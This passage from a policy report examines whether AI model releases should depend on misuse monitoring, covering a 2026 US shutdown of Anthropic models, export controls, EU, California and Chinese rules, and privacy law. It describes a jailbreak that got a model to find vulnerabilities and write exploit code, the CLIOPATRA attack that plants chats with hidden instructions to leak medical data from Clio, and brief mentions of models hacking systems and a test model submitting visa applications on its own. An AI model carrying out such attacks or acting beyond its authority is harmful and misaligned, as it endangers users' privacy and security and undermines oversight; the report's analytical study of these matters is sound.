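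The calculation is probably too optimistic about the worst attackers. Skilled people are more likely to avoid monitored services and are harder to recognise when they use them. A regulator should make separate estimates for different kinds of misuse, such as petty fraud and attacks on hospitals, because an average over all misuse would mostly describe the common, less serious kinds.

### A ban on open weights, or a test of added risk?

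A monitoring condition that applied to every model would in effect ban open-weight releases. Supporters of open weights have good reasons to object. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine how the model works. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt these models to their own systems and depend less on a few large companies. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research. A ban in one country also would not stop a developer in another from publishing a model that everyone can download.

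The main alternative is to ask how much risk a release would add, given what people can already do. Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a skilled attacker could get a new model to do by retraining it, then comparing the result with existing tools, including hosted models. A model well below the frontier would need only a light evaluation, while one that surpassed the best hosted models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

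A regulator that compares each model only with the one before it could approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reviewing the cumulative trend. A downloaded model is riskier than a hosted model of equal skill that blocks dangerous requests and reports attackers, so a regulator that uses the hosted model as its baseline and compares only skill would understate the added risk.

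A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring monitoring only for dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Developers could publish less capable models freely, but would have to keep more capable ones on their own servers until others had caught up or defenders had prepared.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai voluntarily postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to Anthropic, a serious software flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so the delay gave defenders little time to find flaws as well as fix them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly warned about such releases three days after the announcement. OpenAI sells access to hosted models and would benefit from limits on open-weight ones, although that does not make the warning wrong.

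### The US government's advice to watch before restricting

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the evidence neither justified restricting open-weight models at that time nor ruled out restrictions later. The agency recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and act if they became serious enough, possibly by restricting access to weights. It also said the government should consider how much risk open weights add to what already exists.

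The NTIA wanted the government to monitor what models could do and how risks were changing, not what individual users were asking. The government can do this for open-weight models because anyone can test them.

The NTIA wrote its report under a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan and directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for security risks. CAISI has since done much of the evidence-gathering the NTIA recommended, including its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, in September 2026, another of GLM-5.3. But the GLM-5.2 assessment does not specify how capable an open-weight model would have to be before the government acted.

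The timing of the assessments is a more serious problem. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after people could download the model, and the one for GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after its weights were due. If either had found an unacceptable danger, the government could have warned defenders and prepared for the next model, but it could not have recalled the one it had tested. To prevent a dangerous release, it would have to test the model before the developer published the weights, and a foreign developer could refuse.

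## Where have governments tied the release of AI models to monitoring?

The clearest case is in the United States. In June 2026, the government forced two Anthropic models out of use, then let them return after Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect security risks and report malicious activity. The arrangement covers one company, and most of its terms are secret. Other governments mostly require developers to monitor for problems after release without making the release depend on it, although China's rules come close to doing so.

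### Three days from release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A person close to the company said that Anthropic had worked with government officials to test Fable 5 and had received their approval to deploy it, according to Reuters reporting carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

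Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Software maintainers make that request every day, so it is hard for a classifier to judge.

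At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

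The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with them as an export, known as a deemed export.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its account records don't distinguish a Canadian student in Ohio from an American one. The only way to be sure that no foreign national was using the models was to turn them off for everyone, so Anthropic did, while keeping its other models available. Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

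A regulator that bases a rule on something the developer doesn't record may therefore unintentionally impose a ban. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Nationality is also a poor predictor of misuse. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, a German hospital's security team would have lost access to Fable 5, while an American criminal would have kept it.

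### What was the government worried about?

The government did not publish the letter, and the news organisations that saw it stressed different parts. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters reported that Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be right, since Lutnick could have noted the risk without explaining why it had become urgent that Friday.

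Export officials use the term "diversion" for the risk that a product reaches a user or use the government has not approved. Anthropic thought the government was reacting to a jailbreak. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and argued that no developer could release a new model if such a finding justified a recall.

Diversion and jailbreaks call for different remedies. Officials needed to know whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold if they were worried about the jailbreak, and who Anthropic's customers were if they were worried about diversion. A customer with access to Mythos 5 would have had less need for a jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports government concern that partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean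 telecommunications company.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. Others pointed out that customers use these models remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access. The Commerce Department fairly regularly sends companies private letters requiring licences to sell chips to particular buyers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national. A congressional letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (18 June 2026), said that this new use of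 export controls raised important questions for the rest of the AI industry.

### Could other models do the same thing?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

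If those results are right, shutting down Fable 5 did not stop attackers from getting anything that Amazon's researchers had obtained from it. It may even have made attackers harder to detect, if any switched to a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7.

However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its models back. It also tested only what the researchers had obtained with the technique, and more skilled users might obtain more. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. To test that claim, outsiders would have to apply the technique to much harder targets, and nobody has published such a test.

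Critics thought the government had overreacted or was treating Anthropic unfairly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the reason was political. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

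Grayscale won its case against the SEC with this objection, that a regulator must justify treating similar products differently. One possible answer for the Commerce Department is that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was stronger than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 may have performed equally well on Amazon's tasks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. A complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have helped a foreign intelligence service more than a complete failure of GPT-5.5's. This difference fits the stated concern about diversion. But it already existed on 9 June, when the models were released with the government's reported approval, and the Amazon report did little to show that a complete failure was likely.

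### The models return in two stages

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. His letter exempted more than 100 US companies and government agencies, listed in an annex, from the licence requirement. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick could change the list at any time. The other requirements stayed in effect "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, so Fable 5 remained unavailable.

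The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which suggests that the government cared more about who the users were than about how well each version resisted jailbreaks. An attacker is easier to find among the users at about 100 listed organisations than among millions of strangers. The government had also stopped treating nationality as decisive, since a foreign engineer at an approved company could now use the model.

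On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, carried out the evaluation. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 was available again to the approved US organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating over its other partners.

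### What Anthropic promised, and to whom

Lutnick's letter of 30 June identifies three commitments, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic is to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- inform the government of malicious activity.

In the letter, the Commerce Department reserves the right to reconsider the decision, and the need for a licence, if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This makes the commitments something like a monitoring condition, because Anthropic could lose its permission to offer the models without a licence if it fails to detect or report misuse. But Spencer Fane notes that the letter does not define when the controls would return, and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

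Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The classifier makes Fable 5 more resistant to misuse, and would be worth having even if Anthropic shared no information with the government.

Anthropic's own announcement contains a longer list of commitments under four headings:

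- **Early access.** The government can test major new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Information.** Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test the new safeguards built in response, and share threat reports before publishing them.
- **Research.** Anthropic will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
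- **Common standards.** Anthropic will work toward a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Only the commitment about information concerns monitoring, and it differs from the one in Lutnick's letter. The letter refers to "malicious activity", which could include one criminal with one account. Anthropic's version covers "significant" jailbreaks and patterns, and presumably Anthropic decides what is significant. Spencer Fane reads the company's list as the practical detail behind the letter, which is plausible, but also says that the specific terms have not been disclosed. If the Commerce Department and Anthropic understand the reporting duty differently, outsiders won't find out until the two have a dispute about it.

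### Which of these persuaded the government?

The classifier is the most obvious reason for the end of the controls, but it is unlikely to be the only one. It fixed the fault that Amazon had reported, and the controls ended soon afterwards. However, it was made for Fable 5, so it does not explain why Mythos 5 came back first. Anthropic also says that the government's own testers rated the old safeguards as highly as the new ones.

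The only promise in the published extracts from the 26 June letter is to work on protocols, standards and releases. Promises to detect risks and report malicious activity appear in accounts of the letter that opened Fable 5 to the public four days later. This difference would make sense if officials were satisfied with vetted customers for Mythos 5 but wanted monitoring for a model that anyone could use. However, the extracts are weak evidence that the full 26 June letter contained no monitoring promises.

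Anthropic's monitoring also predated late June. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that it combined its safeguards with "thorough monitoring" to detect and shut down successful attacks. The government shut the models down anyway. If monitoring did help to change the government's mind, it was probably because Anthropic now promised to pass on what it found.

One less flattering possibility is that officials wanted Anthropic's cooperation more than any particular safeguard. According to Axios, the administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Lutnick wrote on X that he had worked to ensure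 Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that wording is too vague to identify a safeguard. Another possibility is that the Commerce Department wanted to end a shutdown that was hurting American companies and allied governments, and a list of promises gave it a respectable way to do so.

The public record does not show whether the Commerce Department relies on monitoring or on misuse resistance. The department has not published its evaluation of diversion risk, and Axios reported that it was unclear how the original concerns had been addressed. The classifier and the promises arrived within days of each other, so the timing does not show which one mattered. If Anthropic caught another jailbreak and reported it at once, leaving the models alone would suggest that the department relies on monitoring, while reimposing the controls would suggest that it relies on misuse resistance. The letter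 allows either response, because a new jailbreak could count as a change in circumstances.

### How good a monitoring condition is it?

The arrangement seems a weaker way to learn about misuse than the agreements the SEC required for bitcoin funds. Public information about Lutnick's letter doesn't specify which records Anthropic must share, how quickly it must report, or how anyone would check that its reports are complete. If Anthropic missed or withheld a case, the Commerce Department would probably learn of it only if the harm came to light some other way.

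The department does, however, have strong power to act: it took only hours to stop a product used around the world. That leaves little doubt that a regulator can withdraw a hosted model in practice.

But a penalty this large may discourage reporting. Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days over one technique that it says did no harm. The published parts of the letter contain no promise of leniency for problems that the company reports promptly and fixes.

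The condition also covers only Anthropic. Other companies made no promises under the letter.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which seemed to rule out such a step. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web, but the White House dropped it in May.

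The signed order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

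The order provides for testing before release and some control over the first customers. It includes no check on whether a developer can detect misuse and no requirement to report on users. It creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, not to collect evidence about attackers. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In Becker's terms, that could raise the chance of conviction, but only for attackers somebody has already identified.

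The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for parts of the work.

The framework was due by 1 August. On 9 September, a coalition of AI policy advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The public cannot tell whether the framework contains a monitoring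 condition.

Under the order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know how close its model is to the threshold. Bitcoin applicants also faced an undescribed standard, but they could read the SEC's earlier refusals.

The framework may also not be voluntary in practice. Spencer Fane argues that the Anthropic episode makes it coercive, because developers now know the government can shut down a model by letter.

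### GPT-5.6 goes to approved customers first

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return. Semafor reported that GPT-5.6 went only to a short list of partners approved by the government, and Spencer Fane reports that the government had asked for the restriction. The government was therefore already using staged release before it had finished designing its framework, which was not due for another five weeks. OpenAI said that the reviews its model had gone through were not sustainable.

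None of these accounts suggests that monitoring was a condition of the release. The government seems to have relied on choosing who could use the model, as it did with Mythos 5. This is closer to the thalidomide programme, which restricted the drug to registered patients, than to the SEC's treatment of bitcoin funds, which anyone could buy once they were listed.

A short list of users makes monitoring easier. If 100 known organisations use a model, a developer can learn what each of them normally does with it and call someone when the pattern changes. The remaining danger comes mostly from stolen logins and dishonest employees. But this benefit ends at general release, when most of the possible attackers gain access. A government that uses staged release to gain time still has to decide what it will rely on afterwards. For Fable 5, the government had at least a set of promises, but no comparable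 set is public for GPT-5.6.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

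- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

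The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, so they could include monitoring for misuse. However, much of the text concerns models that misbehave on their own, such as by hacking into systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had recently disclosed such incidents.

One of the main weaknesses of relying on a developer's reports is that nobody checks them, which an outside auditor could address. But under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and unless the company passes them on, the government will not know whether the monitoring works. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so a bad audit does not affect a model's release.

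Under a schedule the companies agreed to in December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

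### Jay Clayton and the task force

The dates came from a meeting with a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the other leaders are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and that the group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

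Clayton is also a former chair of the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and led it when it issued the Winklevoss order in 2018 and refused NYSE Arca's fund in 2020. Those orders are not evidence of how Clayton would regulate AI, because they applied a particular securities law to particular evidence, and the task force has neither the SEC's powers nor its statute.

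The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

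Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic promised something similar in June, but this system would also cover other companies. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate delayed notification. Their first case involved a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications, so they are clearly concerned about misbehaving models as well as misuse.

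If the system gets built, the government could for the first time compare what different developers report. It would have reason to question a company that reported two jailbreaks a year while its rivals each reported fifty. But the first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and without a legal duty to report, the companies with the worst monitoring will have the least to report.

### A FINRA for frontier AI?

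Some US politicians and executives want a permanent body between AI companies and the government, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. In an August 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Zac Morgan names Google DeepMind executive Demis Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as supporters of the idea.

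Developers would submit frontier models to a proposed regulatory body for examination before release and monitoring afterwards. Morgan quotes one proponent, Mark Thomas, as saying that membership would be compulsory, the industry would pay, and a government agency could direct or veto the body's actions. The body's rules would have the force of law for members, and a company could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court, a right Anthropic did not have under Lutnick's letter.

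A body like this could make monitoring a condition of release for the whole industry and compare accounts across companies to find users who split a harmful project among several models. It could offer people who understand the attacks salaries that a government agency might struggle to match. But the companies that paid for it would benefit from a lenient standard, so its strictness would depend largely on how often the supervising agency used its veto. It would also have no power over a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights.

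Morgan objects on constitutional grounds. The US Constitution requires that officials with real executive power be appointed through a process involving Congress. FINRA enforces federal law, but its officers are not appointed that way, so Morgan thinks FINRA is unlawful and a similar body for AI would be too. The foundation has made the same argument about FINRA in court, in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If that argument succeeds, supporters could still give the monitoring to a government agency, or limit the private body to advising one.

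### Rules in the European Union, California and China

Three other sets of rules require some monitoring. The table compares them with the Commerce Department's arrangement with Anthropic.

| Rules | Is monitoring a condition of release or a duty after it? | Who sees the data? | Who can withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter to Anthropic | Apparently a condition of continued release, for two models | Anthropic, which reports malicious activity to the government | The Commerce Department can require a licence again |
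| EU AI Act and code of practice | A duty after release, which developers plan for beforehand | The developer; the EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents and can ask for more | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California's SB 53 | A duty after release to report critical incidents | The developer; a state office receives the reports | Nobody under this law, though the attorney general can seek fines |
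| China's rules for generative AI services | Partly a condition of launch, and a duty afterwards | The provider, which must report illegal use; regulators can inspect | Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before release, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for severe disruption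 of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

The AI Office does not approve the model, however. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and can cite its own monitoring as one reason that it is. Reports of serious incidents also tend to leave out attacks that the developer stops. The Commission has the broadest formal powers of any Western regulator in the table. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a recall. The Act also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, but a recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

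California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A developer with poor monitoring can still release its model, as long as it is honest about its practices. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

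China's rules come closest to a general monitoring condition. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose public AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, providers do both before launch. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for enough staff, given the service's size, to monitor what it produces. After launch, a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records, and report the case to the authorities.

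China therefore has several elements that Lutnick's letter lacks, including published rules, a record-keeping obligation and a duty that applies to every provider of such a service. But the rules mainly target illegal content, which in China includes much political speech, and a provider could do well at catching that content while missing someone who was writing attack code. The rules also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that runs a chatbot on GLM-5.3 has to file, but a person who downloads the weights and runs the model at home does not, because they are not providing a service to anyone.

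## What does monitoring cost in privacy, fairness and concentrated power?

A provider that can find people writing attack code can use the same system to find people criticising the government, and China's rules give some indication of this risk. A condition that helps catch a lot of misuse could still be a bad rule if it compromised honest users' privacy, blocked products because the regulator was short of staff, helped officials punish companies they disliked, or left the market to a few large firms.

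### How private are conversations with AI models?

An investigator using one of the SEC's surveillance agreements might learn when somebody bought bitcoin, whereas AI logs can contain a person's symptoms, divorce plans and opinion of the president. Because misuse is rare, nearly everyone whose conversations a detector scans is innocent.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private papers. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they hand to a company, such as bank records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that a broad reading of this "third-party doctrine" would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected.

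The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, police had obtained data from Google on phones near a credit union during a robbery. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that this was a search, even though the data covered only a short period and a company held it. The majority compared location histories to emails and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers.

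*Chatrie* does not mention AI. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think a 2010 appeals court ruling on stored emails is a better precedent for chat logs than *Chatrie*, because it protects the content of what people write. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, requires a warrant for both prompts and answers. In 2025, investigators got a warrant for OpenAI to identify a suspect who had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

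A US regulator probably could not demand to read people's conversations without a warrant. It could ask the developer to read them instead, since the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not companies. But a court may treat a company's search as the government's if the government made the company do it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. Appeals courts have upheld the law for that reason, and one wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

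A monitoring condition is closer to a requirement to search than to a duty to report, because a developer that declines to search cannot release its model. A duty to report would be easier to defend in court, but de Mello Barreto points out that it gives companies a reason not to look for misuse.

Banking law offers a compromise between monitoring and privacy. Since 1970, US banks have had to keep certain records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld these requirements partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. For AI, de Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for specified catastrophic risks, banning bulk transfers of unflagged conversations, deleting data on a schedule, and barring police from using it to pursue lesser crimes.

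Stored records attract people who want them for other purposes. After Google began complying with warrants to identify phones near a crime scene, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. OpenAI received only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, Stanford CIS (2025) reported, so the number could grow a lot. A court in the *New York Times* copyright case also ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

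Monitoring can also weaken a user's legal position. A judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. One reason, PYMNTS reports, was that consumer AI services may keep users' data and share it with regulators.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies as well as governments, and a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Preventing misuse can provide one, and OpenAI tells European users that it monitors content for this purpose. But companies may collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. Stricter rules cover data about health, political opinions and sex life. A private company also generally needs specific authority in law to process data about criminal offences, so a shared list of suspected attackers would need careful legal drafting.

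The EU's top court has also limited what governments can make companies keep. In 2014 it struck down a law that required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. Later rulings allowed targeted retention, and broader retention during a serious threat to national security. These cases concerned records of who contacted whom rather than what they said, so a rule making developers keep every conversation would be even harder to defend.

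### Can a developer monitor without reading?

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards small groups, and uses a model to describe the rest. Another model then removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst might see that many people want help with job applications, but not who they are. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

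Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules. But to act against accounts, Anthropic ran Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and staff could link the results to individual users. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding an isolated example of extreme misuse.

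Even the more private version may leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical conversations. If Clio discards groups smaller than 50, an attacker can plant 49 chats that resemble the target's, so that the group survives only if the target's chat joins it. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions to put the target's illness in the group's summary. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and was almost never wrong when confident. The attack worked on fewer target chats when they were mixed into a larger collection.

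Anthropic reported in August 2026 that outside testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers' audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published summaries. They want formal guarantees instead of layers of filters.

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that no one person's data can change them much. If *P*₀ is the chance of some result without a person's data and *P*₁ is the chance with it, the system guarantees that

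*P*₁ ≤ *k* × *P*₀,

where *k* is slightly more than 1 if the protection is strong. Say *k* is 1.1, and the system raises an alarm 1% of the time when nobody is planning an attack. When one person is planning an attack, it can raise the alarm at most 1.1% of the time. The guarantee that protects an honest user hides a lone attacker equally well. A regulator could use differential privacy to learn whether misuse is rising, but not to find the person responsible.

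A monitoring system has to examine individual conversations to catch people who misuse AI, though it can limit who sees the results. The system OpenAI is testing for business customers hides conversations from OpenAI, so a customer that is wrongly cut off may have to disclose the conversation to appeal. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the challenges for such designs. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that zero retention never applied to consumer plans. Banks got more private monitoring because they had bargaining power that people who ask a chatbot about their depression lack.

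Another design lets users check what the developer sees. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the model inside protected hardware that the provider cannot look into. Before any user data leaves, the system records what is leaving, who will receive it and why, in a log that the user can read and the provider cannot secretly alter. This slowed an AI agent's tasks by only about 0.5%. But if the system were used for misuse reports, the log would warn attackers that someone had reported them. A regulator could allow a delay before the user sees the entry, but the user would then have to trust that the delay would end.

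Some services rule out human review. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* describes an assistant whose conversations Meta cannot inspect. A monitoring condition that required human review would prohibit this service, even if few people misused it.

### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried before to promote a technology on the condition that officials could look inside it. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that proposals to monitor the computing used for AI revive the debate over that approach.

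In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of that call's key. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the field passed a check. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it the standard, and export controls limited sales of other strong encryption abroad.

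In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. The receiving device would accept the fake field, but investigators could not use it to recover the key, so people could use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. Finding a field that passed took about 40 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested, which was too slow for a phone call but fast enough for an email.

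The flaw was embarrassing, but few people wanted the chip anyway. Americans could get free encryption software for which nobody else held a key, and foreign customers had no reason to buy phones whose calls the US government could decrypt. The administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys. By 2000 it had also loosened most of the export controls.

A monitoring condition for AI could fail in the same ways as Clipper. Users will attack the monitoring, so testers should too, and people who object to it can switch to open-weight models. But they would give up more by switching, because the best open-weight models are months behind the best hosted ones, while free encryption was about as good as Clipper's. Key escrow would also have exposed conversations that only the participants could otherwise read, whereas most AI developers already handle their customers' conversations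 as readable text. The Clipper precedent counts most against forcing companies to weaken services like Meta's.

### What if the regulator is the missing piece?

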